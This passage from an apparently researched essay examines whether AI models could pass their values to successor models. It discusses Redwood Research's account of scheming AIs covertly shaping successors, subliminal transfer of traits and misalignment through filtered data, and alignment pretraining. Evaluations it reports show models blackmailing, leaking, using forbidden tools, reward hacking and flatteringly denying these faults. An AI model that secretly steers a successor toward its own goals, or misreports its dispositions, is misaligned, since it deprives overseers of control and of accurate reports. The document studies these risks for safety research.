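| Improve, recognise, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
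| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AIs to gain easier abilities first. Most people can follow the argument that a misaligned AI is dangerous, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment, so he thinks the third row is by far the most likely. He predicted in 2024 that AI progress would level off around human ability, at least if the AIs could decide. The last three rows would be likely only if aligning an AI were easier than improving one, and in that case humans would probably soon learn to align AIs too.

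The AI in this story foresees that its successor may learn some wrong goal, which is enough to make it stop, but it doesn't know which goal, so it can't write even one case that distinguishes that goal from the intended one. The story also assumes that the AI has its own goals and acts to protect them. An AI that mostly wants to do what its developers ask might build a successor because they asked. Anthropic asked Claude to help train later Claude models, so Claude's participation is a weak test of the prediction.

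Replying to comments on the Alignment Forum as petersalib, he said an AI might be able to predict a change in values just before it happened, and stop improving. But he doubted this unless the AI had solved interpretability and could monitor the relevant parameters. His case for pessimism therefore depends on interpretability remaining unsolved, as it is today, and he doesn't prove that it must.

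### If the lab failed, why would its AI succeed?

*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, makes the argument more bluntly. A schemer is an AI that secretly works against its developers, and it might want to shape its successor's training so that the successor shares its goals. But the lab had already tried to align the schemer and failed, and it is unclear why the schemer would do better with its successor.

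A scheming model would also have to work covertly, with less feedback on how the training was going. It might not have had time to work out what it values, in which case it wouldn't know what to align its successor to. It could get around this by making the successor loyal to the schemer, but Redwood Research thinks this would be hard to do in secret.

The argument is convincing for schemers, but most of the handicaps disappear when an AI author works openly with its developers, because it can use the lab's computers and records, and people can check its results. A weaker form of the argument still applies. If a lab failed to give its AI the intended goal, that is evidence that its methods don't work reliably, and the AI starts from the same methods. The AI might improve on them if it is a better researcher than the lab's staff, but that wouldn't depend on self-knowledge. If the lab succeeded,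 the argument doesn't apply, but an AI that got the right goal by luck wouldn't know how to reproduce that result in its successor.

Yudkowsky and Soares write on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that today's AIs understand their own weights no better than people understand the neurons in their skulls. They expect this to change. An AI might become capable enough to read and edit its weights, or it might design a new kind of AI that is easier to understand. Their pessimism is about what such an AI would choose to do with this ability. They seem to think that an author can't yet inspect a model's goals but might eventually be able to.

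### What researchers can already inspect

The claim that no one can ever foresee which rule training will produce is already false for very small models. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues could often tell which rule a parentheses model would follow on distinguishing strings without testing it on any. They examined its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each position in the input counts towards the result. In some models, a head tracked the places where a string broke the nesting rule. Models that showed this pattern on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on the distinguishing ones.

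When the researchers disabled attention patterns of the most common type, the models got better at nesting. The pattern was a sign that a model had learned the nesting rule, even though it interfered with applying that rule. An author might therefore predict what a model will do without understanding how the model does it. However, the researchers had 270 models to compare and knew both rules in advance. They expect the approach to be harder in large models, where individual attention heads matter less.

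That method examines a model after training. Wang and Murfet went further and tried to choose the rule beforehand, by adjusting the data. They used a quantity called the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how precisely the weights must be set for a solution to work. It is low when many nearby settings work equally well. If solutions A and B fit n training examples equally well, then, ignoring smaller terms, a theory of Bayesian learning gives

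log(odds of A over B) ≈ (λ_B − λ_A) × log n

which means that the odds are about n raised to the power λ_B − λ_A. With a million examples and a difference of 0.5, A would be favoured by about 1,000 to 1. Whether ordinary training follows these odds is a hypothesis with some support.

To change how often models learned each rule, Wang and Murfet estimated how much each training example raised or lowered λ for each rule. They found that strings like `(())))`, which are nested except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end, raised λ for the nesting rule. When they added more of these strings to the data and trained 100 new models, every model learned to count. They expected strings with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets to raise λ for the counting rule. Adding those raised the models' average accuracy from 31% to 50% on strings that distinguish the two rules, where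 a perfect score means the model learned nesting.

Both rules reject all of the added strings, so none was a distinguishing case. An author can thus influence which of two goals a model learns using only data on which the goals agree. But to measure the effect on each rule, the researchers first needed trained models that followed it, and they needed distinguishing strings to tell those models apart. The second intervention also worked for a reason the theory had not predicted. It made nesting easier but did not make counting more demanding.

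Work on ordinary text is at an earlier stage. *Structural Inference* (2025) used the same kind of measurement to connect repeated phrases in the training data with the induction circuit, a mechanism that continues a phrase by finding its earlier occurrence. Wang and Murfet then showed, in a language model with 3 million parameters, that giving those phrases no weight in training almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, while giving them extra weight made it form sooner. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) describes the earlier results as established for very small language models.

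A property of the training data alone may sometimes be enough to predict what a model will learn. According to *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), Kawata and colleagues derived a measure of data diversity that predicts whether a transformer will learn to retrieve information by its content or by its position. The switch between the two is sharp, and only retrieval by content keeps working in new conditions. The language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* learned a similar shortcut, choosing answers by position, and kept using it on data they had never trained on.

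None of these methods needs self-knowledge, and for now they cover only a small part of the problem. In *Position*, a paper calling for a science of training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can predict a large model's final training loss quite well from its size and training compute. A few other regularities seem to hold across sizes and architectures. For instance, language models learn how common single words are before they learn how common word pairs are. But researchers mostly can't yet make such predictions for biases or safety-relevant behaviour.

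One open problem that Biderman and colleagues list is how to train an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they really work in it. The target for each profession is a single known number, and nobody disputes what it means. Giving the training images the same proportions doesn't achieve even this simple goal, and no current training method does.

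## The case that similar training passes values on without foresight

An AI might not need to foresee anything to pass on its values. If a training process tends to produce certain values, an AI that got those values from it can run a similar process on a bigger model and expect a successor much like itself. It doesn't have to understand its own values or how training produced them. Salib's metal-bending AI reused its own training objective and got a successor that preferred casting. If the training had reliably produced a preference for bending, the same method would have worked.

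One example can be strong evidence of what the next training run will produce. Suppose training could produce any of 100 goals. There is an even chance that the process gives the same goal every time or picks one at random on each run. Nobody knows in advance which goal a consistent process would give, so each has a 1% chance of appearing in the first run. If that run produces an AI that wants to bend metal, the chance that the next run does the same rises from 1% to about 50% (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01).

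Most of that jump comes from assuming that the process may well be firm. If the chance that it is firm were only 5%, the figure would be about 6%.

### Repeating a process and choosing a goal

Redwood Research distinguishes two ways a scheming AI could get a successor that shares its goals. In "convergence", the successor has similar goals by default. In "alignment", the AI steers the successor's training towards the goals it wants. The argument that an AI will fail where its lab failed applies only to alignment. If a lab tries to give an AI the goal of making paper clips and the AI ends up with the goal of bending metal, the lab has failed, but it has also shown that its methods can produce an AI with that goal.

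The same evidence lowers the developers' chance of getting the goal they intended. If that goal, paper clips, was among the 100 possible goals, its chance on the next run has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. The AI is better off than its developers only because it happens to want what the training produced. If the training had tended to produce the intended goal, repeating it would have worked just as well for the developers.

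Passing on its values through similar training doesn't help an AI that wants its successor to have the developers' goal rather than its own. Christiano's corrigible agent, for example, would reproduce the flaws in its own preferences by repeating its training. The developers might well repeat the training themselves, because a proxy goal that passes every test looks like a success.

An AI might also accept a successor whose values nearly match its own. Some people would be fairly content to leave the future to another civilisation that arose much as ours did, and an AI could take the same view of a successor produced by similar training.

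### Common goals and odd ones

Suppose 60% of training runs produce the same goal, and forty rare goals turn up in 1% of runs each. A successor then has a 60% chance of sharing its predecessor's goal if that goal is the common one, but a 1% chance if it is one of the rare ones. Most of the 100 models that Wang and Murfet trained on parentheses learned to count them, so a model that had learned to check nesting would usually have been wrong to expect the next run to produce the same rule.

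Some goals look like products of training. An AI that wants to harvest all available energy so that it can correctly answer as many queries as possible might reasonably guess that the next model will want this too. An AI that wants every chimpanzee to have six fingers on its right hand and four on its left would have no good reason to expect its successor to share its goal. But to tell whether its goal is likely to recur, an AI has to know what the goal is and judge how often training would produce it. That judgement is a prediction about training, and the argument was supposed to work without one.

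### Selfish goals, and what a model takes itself to be

Two people who both want to be rich share a goal in one sense, but one of them getting rich doesn't give the other what she wants. Similarly, if an AI wants certain inputs because they feel good, a successor with the same kind of preference will want those inputs for itself. Redwood Research thinks this basically rules out convergence for selfish AIs. It also expects many misaligned AIs to be either selfish or unsure what they would value on reflection, and it sees that uncertainty as another reason to doubt that a successor would agree with them.

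A reader disputes the last step in a comment on the Redwood Research post. The reader argues that an AI can be unsure of its own values and still believe that similar AIs would reach the same values after enough thought, as some people believe about humans. That seems right, but such an AI would be relying on a theory of reflection rather than on its training.

The objection about selfishness also assumes that the successor is somebody else. A person can safely assume this, but a language model's "I" could refer to several things. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, fine-tuned five open models on short dialogues that defined "I" as the model's weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. They wrote a separate set of 1,200 dialogues for each definition and screened out any dialogue that expressed a wish or a value judgement.

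They then gave the models a scenario in which the model had built a more capable successor on an operator's instructions and had to decide how to set it up. The original models put the successor under the operator's direction 96% of the time and made it a continuation of themselves 4% of the time. The versions whose "I" meant a family, a goal or a set of preferences chose continuation 43% to 48% of the time. The versions whose "I" meant weights or a running process, which a successor can't share, chose it 10% or 11% of the time.

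These were multiple-choice answers about an imaginary situation, from one training run per version, so they are weak evidence about what a model would do with real control. They do suggest that "a successor like me" has no fixed meaning: any system that pursues the same goal counts as one if "I" means the goal, but a newly trained model is a different individual if "I" means the weights.

### A successor trained to be different

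Developers change the data, model size and training methods when they build a successor, and the parentheses experiments showed that one extra layer can reverse the effect of a training setting.

Pope, an AI safety researcher, has argued that current models get their behaviour mostly from their training data, and that most improvements to architectures and algorithms have been "value neutral", favouring no particular values. The parentheses results are a tiny counterexample. If he is right about large models, a successor trained on similar data could be much bigger than its predecessor and still end up with similar values.

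Developers could also deliberately vary the training. Redwood Research suggests changing major elements, such as the data, between generations, so that two misaligned models are less likely to have the same goals and work together. A developer might regenerate all the data based on its constitution, make every arbitrary choice differently, and shuffle the order of the reinforcement learning tasks in case a model picks up its goal from the first one. Large changes are expensive, and they could add risk by forcing developers to use methods they aren't used to. It would be cheaper to vary the training only of models built to study scheming and never deployed.

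Even then, some of the new data may come from the old model. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes how companies run a model on problems with checkable answers, keep the reasoning that led to correct ones, and train later models on it. Experiments on small, artificial cases suggest that such text can carry values as well as skills, even when companies select it for being correct.

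### Preferences carried by numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from data that seem to have nothing to do with them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
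2. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat". In one experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), it did so 87% of the time after training on 25,800 lists.

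That student's training had changed only a very small adapter. When Feng and colleagues let the same data change all the weights, the figure was 3%. Nief and colleagues had seen a similar contrast and concluded that the effect was an artifact of LoRA, the usual method for training adapters. Feng and colleagues disagree. They adjusted the learning rate for each adapter size and found that transfer fell steadily as adapters got larger. They also found that training all the weights could transfer the preference, given far more data. Restricting how much a model can change seems to strengthen the effect, the opposite of what they had expected.

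The effect can still be fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using the student's default system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that prompt and 13% without it, compared with 9% before training.

For a successor, the most important question is whether teacher and student have to start as the same model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between independently initialised models. Their theoretical explanation is that, under certain conditions, if two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's outputs moves it towards the other. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this on small models whose training histories they could compare. They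 counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any of the control students did.

| How teacher and student were related | Successful runs | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
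| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is usually slight without one. A successor made by further training its author's weights is much more susceptible to it than one trained from scratch.

Tang and colleagues also tried a method closer to giving feedback, in which the student writes ordinary text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, including pairings of two generations of Qwen models. The smallest model passed it to every larger one in its family up to 2.8 billion parameters, about 18 times its size, but picked up little from any of them. This method can expose the student to the teacher's probabilities for the word "bear",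 and in a variant that ignored animal names, almost nothing passed from the smallest model to the next size up.

The strength of the teacher's preference only partly predicted how much of it the student picked up. Tang and colleagues gave their teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents about bears. When they moved the relevant statements from the end of each document to the beginning, the teacher liked bears about as much, but the student picked up much less of the preference. So a model that knew exactly how much it liked bears still couldn't have said how much of that preference its successor would inherit.

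### Misalignment that passes through good answers

A liking for cats is very different from a goal. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of experiment with harmful behaviour in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They made teachers misaligned by fine-tuning them on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as bad medical advice, then had each teacher answer harmless requests. Another model filtered out any answer that looked misaligned. The students started as copies of the aligned model that the experimenters had fine-tuned to make the teachers.

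With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the teachers gave misaligned answers to 83% of test questions on average, compared with about 7% for the original model. Students that imitated the teachers' answers to ordinary requests gave misaligned answers to 58% of test questions, and students trained on the teachers' solutions to maths problems did so for 26%. When the students wrote their own answers to the ordinary requests and the teachers only scored the words, the misaligned share was 67%. An AI author could apparently pass on its faults through feedback alone.

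The data mostly affected how much misalignment passed to the students, while the teacher determined the contexts in which it appeared. In one test, students learned from a bad medical tutor, but the text they learned on came from a different model, trained to give bad sports summaries. They misbehaved in much the same contexts as students that learned from the tutor on its own text.

The process can also pass on the values developers want. When Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher to train misaligned students, the students returned to nearly the original model's level of alignment.

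This effect is a worse problem for an AI author with a proxy goal than mislabelling a few cases. The author could label every example correctly and its successor might still move towards the proxy. Neither the author nor a human reviewer would find anything wrong in the text. Human developers who use AI-written data or AI feedback run the same risk, so the effect gives neither AI nor human authors an advantage in foresight.

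Passing values on through data also doesn't guarantee a faithful copy. Pope gives the example of a model with a slight bias against some group of people. The model filters its successor's training data by removing whatever it finds implausible, and it removes a few too many favourable texts about that group. The successor is a little more biased, so it removes more of them from the next model's data. A bias that was barely noticeable in the first model could become strong after several generations.

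### Stories about how AIs behave

Values might also pass through text that describes AIs, whoever writes it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and a second on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Two others were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic articles, stories and papers about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in the synthetic text for one model and badly in the synthetic text for the other.

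Tice and colleagues then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it pursue the developers' goals or secretly pursue the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

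| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples reduced misalignment far more than removing bad ones. The difference also persisted after further training in following instructions and giving safe answers. The model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, on questions with matching documents and a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. Each condition had only one training run, because each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time.

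Forethought suggests that a model might pick up expectations about itself in the same way, from what people write online about "Claude" or "ChatGPT". An AI's public reputation would then shape its successor without any of those writers choosing that.

These experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a harder test, with a model about the size of its o4-mini. During midtraining, an extra stage between pre-training and later refinement, the researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, and another on the same number about badly behaved ones. They trained a third copy on neither set. All three copies then had supervised training and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

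On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though closer together. In realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same on most tests, and on one the copy trained on bad examples behaved better. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI found that more reinforcement learning had a bigger effect than the documents.

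Other results are more favourable. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first been trained on text about different specifications for their behaviour. Baines and colleagues cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that some effects of such training last through reinforcement learning.

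In their own trading-voyage experiments, Baines and colleagues found only partial inheritance. The charter has seven rules, and in one experiment the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. Reading about the charter beforehand raised GLM-4.5-Air's success on the other two from 19% to 53%. Part of that gain came from worked examples in the documents, and the gain shrank when the researchers replaced those examples with descriptions.

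The effect also depended on the method of later training. Baines and colleagues gave another model, Gemma-4-26B, voyages where following the charter always meant choosing the cheapest crew. After supervised fine-tuning, the version that had read the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than a control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was 8 points, and both versions usually chose the cheapest crew. When the model could reason in writing first, it often discussed the charter and sometimes quoted it word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew.

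## Do models know their own values and dispositions?

Gemma-4-26B sometimes quoted the trading charter word for word and then hired the cheapest crew. A model's statements about its values can be a poor guide to its behavior, which is a problem for an AI author trying to find proxy goals by examining itself.

A model that wants its successor to admit uncertainty might know how it behaves now, for example that it hedges more when a user sounds cautious. It might know how it would behave in a situation it has never encountered, for example that it would bluff to an impatient traveller. Or it might know something about its training, for example that the people who rated its answers liked hedging. It could be right about any of these and wrong about the others. The second kind of knowledge matters most here, because a proxy goal becomes visible only in situations that training left out.

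### When self-knowledge is privileged

People can learn about their own minds the way they learn about other people's, for instance by reading psychology or noticing patterns in past behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) explains that introspection is generally supposed to be different, because people can use it only to learn about their own minds.

A language model is trained on a lot of text about language models. If it writes "I sometimes give in when users push back", it may be right simply because most chatbots do. A correct self-description therefore shows privileged self-knowledge only if an outsider with the same information describes the model less accurately. The outsider can be a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, or the same model answering a question about AI systems in general. If the outsider is equally accurate,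 the self-description may still be true and useful, but a human author could have got the same information elsewhere.

Tests without this control can make models look introspective when they may not be. *Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own internal activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input text did just as well. When the labels no longer matched anything in the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

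### Models that describe their own habits

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, set out the now-standard test of a model's self-knowledge. They fine-tuned a model to predict some feature of its own answer to a prompt, such as the second word, without writing the answer. Then they trained a second model to make the same predictions from records of the first one's behaviour. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's records, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. Models could also predict their own behaviour after the experimenters had changed it.

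Models did not show this ability on long answers. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, models had no advantage in predicting themselves (74.5% against 76.5%).

*Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that a model could pass this test by simulation, processing the prompt as if it were about to answer and then reporting the feature in question. This gives the model privileged access to its own behaviour, but only on that prompt. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song and colleagues suggest that a model may also predict itself better than another model does without any introspection, simply because the two differ in training data or inductive biases. In their experiments, models' stated judgements about sentences matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models.

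In January 2025, Betley and colleagues reported something closer to knowledge of values. They fine-tuned models into habits such as choosing risky options or writing insecure code, and the models could then describe those habits. One such description was "The code I write is insecure." *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites this as evidence that models can sometimes describe a policy they have learned only implicitly.

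Plunkett and colleagues ran an experiment much like the flight-booking example on language models. They fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models then reported those weights accurately. If Alice's assistant had been a language model, it might have been able to tell her that it preferred night flights. This is about the best evidence available that an AI author could identify what it has learned.

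However, a fairly simple process might produce some of these reports. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answers with words from a list of 50 random labels. The model learned to correctly answer "What will my first word likely be?" when its output was restricted to those labels, though it never saw the question during training. The researchers suggest that a model trained to give an answer also comes to associate that answer with questions about itself.

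In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the habit, so anyone who read the fine-tuning data could have described it too. A proxy goal is a habit that nobody chose, and emergent misalignment is closer to that because the broad bad behaviour isn't in the narrow training data. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that misaligned models' descriptions of themselves change when further training realigns them. That is encouraging, but a model that has learned to play a villain might describe itself as one as part of the role.

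### Noticing a planted thought

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried a more direct test in 2025. He took the pattern of internal activity that goes with some concept, such as writing in capital letters, and added it to a Claude model's activity while the model processed an unrelated question. In the prompt, he told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" this way and asked whether it detected one. The text contained no trace of the injection, so no one could have detected it from the text alone.

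The models sometimes succeeded. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, did best. Later training also strongly affected the results. Some older Claude models tended to refuse introspective exercises, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that these models may notice only that something is odd. The paper added trials that left the model's activity alone but put a line in the prompt such as "You are obsessed with X." Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed Lindsey's original test with few false alarms, often labelled these trials as injected thoughts too. Given "someone manipulated the prompt" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The experimenters couldn't test the Claude models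 from the original study, which might do better. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald found that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the concept.

Even a reliable ability to notice oddities would be of limited use to an AI author, because a proxy goal is part of how the model normally works and so wouldn't seem odd.

### Nine evaluations of what models say they would do

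Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested knowledge of dispositions on a much larger scale. Their nine evaluations measured:

- discrimination in decisions such as loans and parole
- use of a forbidden tool under pressure
- factual knowledge
- giving in to a user who disagrees
- reward hacking, here picking an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- breaking an airline's policies for a pushy customer
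- handing that customer to a human
- lying under pressure
- blackmail, leaking and letting someone die, in scenarios that threaten the model's goals

Six of the twelve entries were small or mid-sized models. The other six were three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each run with and without reasoning.

Each evaluation has several conditions, which in the test of giving in are exam subjects. The model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, the user insists on a different option, and the researchers record how often the model abandons its answer. They also ask the model to predict that rate for each subject. The correlation between predicted and actual rates measures how well the model knows where it is weak. Perfect predictions would score 1. Llama-3.3-70B scores 0 because it predicted a rate of 0% for every subject, which doesn't distinguish the subjects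 where it gives in more often from those where it gives in less.

The table gives the average correlation across models and evaluations for different ways of making the prediction.

| What the predictor had to go on | Whose behaviour the question was about | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | Capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
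| The model's record in other conditions | The model itself | 0.19 |
| The same record, read by Claude Sonnet 4 | The model under test | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | Capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items, shown to the other models | Each of those models itself | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody asked anything | 0.53 |

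Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. Predictions with a correlation of 0.24 account for about 6% of the variation between conditions, and those with a correlation of 0.53 account for about 28%. Because of measurement noise, even a perfect predictor would score below 1, but 0.24 is still less than a third of the highest attainable correlation.

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is too small to be meaningful, so asking a model about itself brought no visible gain over asking it about AI agents in general. The 0.53 isn't quite a fair comparison because it uses measured behaviour rather than predictions, but human developers could use the same method, since they can measure other models.

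If all the models behave alike, each has little to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behaviour is specific to one model. The share was only about 4% for factual knowledge, because models find the same subjects hard. It was about 97% for breaking airline policies, where the other models' average did not help predict a model's behaviour (−0.09). Self-knowledge had the most room to help there, yet models that saw the test items reached just 0.11. This result is shaky because the evaluation had only seven test conditions and the models saw only the start of a long interaction.

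Another check compared each model's predictions about itself with every model's behaviour. The fit was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the others'. A model's predictions added a little beyond the other models' average, mainly for discrimination and giving in to users, so they may contain a little information specific to that model. Blandfort and Pawar think models have mostly learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them.

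Frontier models were no better at describing themselves, although the uncertainty is large enough that a small improvement is possible. They were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried sampling each model's behaviour on new scenarios written from the same descriptions. This method was weak on average, at 0.14, but it reached 0.56 on blackmail and the related scenarios, where it beat every other method.

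### The flattering answer

Models answer differently when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, their predictions for themselves were 15 percentage points lower on average. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, their predictions for themselves were 7 points higher.

A flattering answer is sometimes the more accurate one. On reward hacking, models' predictions for themselves were on average only 2 points too low, while their predictions for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. But models underestimated their own use of forbidden tools by 42 points, and all of them gave the same flat denial. On blackmail and the related scenarios, they mostly predicted 0%, even after reading the whole scenario, including the emails.

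When asked "Would you do this?", models seem to state a policy ("I would not") rather than give an estimate, as they do when asked about AI agents in general. They deny the bad behaviour more strongly when the question spells it out. A small Gemini model predicted an average reward-hacking rate of 75% from a vague description, but 0% when the description made clear that this meant choosing the wrong answer for points.

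The models might know the truth and withhold it, which is hard to tell from ignorance from the outside. Blandfort and Pawar tried promising anonymity, using slang, and asking only how many items on a list of behaviours applied. One slang prompt that also told the model such behaviour was common got a useful answer from Llama 4 Maverick (0.47), but not from other models.

An AI author asking itself where its training went wrong would tend to deny the faults it needs to find. It might do better to ask what faults a typical AI assistant would have, but a human author can ask a model the same question.

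### Training a model to know itself

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for describing itself accurately, so developers might only need to add training that does. Blandfort and Pawar tried this on four models, using the bias towards answering "yes" whatever the question, which varies a lot between models. They showed each model sample questions and trained it to predict how many of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes", with the correct number taken from its own record of answers. The correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's predicted and actual bias on new categories of question rose from 0.46 to 0.93.

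But the weights that hold the self-description also produce the behaviour. As Llama learned to predict its bias, the bias shifted by about 27 percentage points, so the record it had learned from described its old behaviour. Researchers could measure the new bias and train again, but that might shift it again. The process may settle down, since Gemma-4-31B's bias shifted by only 5 points and its predictions were already close to stable after one round. Even Llama predicted its changed behaviour much better than it had predicted its old behaviour, so this kind of training can still be useful when it shifts the bias.

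A bigger obstacle is that the training taught the model so little beyond the task itself. When Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama on Binder and colleagues' task, its accuracy at predicting its own answer to a single prompt rose from 46% to 74%. Its knowledge of its general dispositions barely changed, with a correlation of 0.18 before training and 0.19 after. They tentatively suggest that training can teach a model to report its coming answer because its internal activity already contains information about that answer while it processes the prompt. By their account, how often the model gives in to users across hundreds of situations isn't present in its activity at any one moment, so training can only teach it that figure as a separate fact.

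A proxy goal is a disposition of that second kind, spread over many situations.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

An AI author looking for distinguishing cases could change one feature of a training case and ask what it would do then. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested something very similar. They built a system in which an AI investigator looks for a model's strange responses, edits the prompt, and samples the model many times to see which edits change its response.

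In one example, Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing this function:

`randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min`

Gemma described `randomNum(10, 2)` as returning numbers from 2 to 9, but the real range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`. It had relied on the parameter names rather than the arithmetic. Few people would include reliance on parameter names in a list of possible proxies.

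Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of these experiments into yes-or-no questions, such as whether renaming the parameters would change the answer, and trained models to answer them about their own responses. The training generalized to new investigations, to prompts from a different source, and to the test with planted hints, which was not used in training. Earlier training of this kind had generalized much less. This is progress over the older results described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in which models used planted hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

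Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on data about itself and the other, but this did not give them privileged self-knowledge. Each model learned to predict the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. On the new investigations, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and saw only the transcript.

Karvonen and colleagues note that earlier results with planted hints were mixed. Li and colleagues found privileged self-knowledge in that setting, but Binder and colleagues did not.

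Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. The explanations helped weaker models predict what the explained model would do, but misled stronger models with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. An AI author's account of its own habits could mislead its developers in the same way.

Human developers had no advantage here either. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not help an outside AI predict the effect of an edit. But anyone with access to the model can run the edited prompt instead of predicting its effect.

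### What a model knows about its training

There is much less evidence on training history, and it comes more from people tracing faults back to the training data than from models remembering it. Karvonen and colleagues discuss two cases from earlier research. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt because its fine-tuning data mistakenly paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language. In the other, a model had memorised a problem with the wrong answer in training, and it kept stating that answer even though its own reasoning had reached the right one.

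The researchers got the idea for both causes from a tool that turns a model's internal activity into plain language, but Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess them from a description of the behaviour alone. So an AI author might well work out which kind of data gave it a habit, but it would be inferring this from its behaviour, and another capable model could do the same for a human author.

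The memorised answer also shows that a training document can influence a model without the model recognising the influence. Being able to recite documents wouldn't help a model much in identifying which ones influenced a habit, since it may remember thousands that had no effect on that habit.

### Misaligned without knowing it

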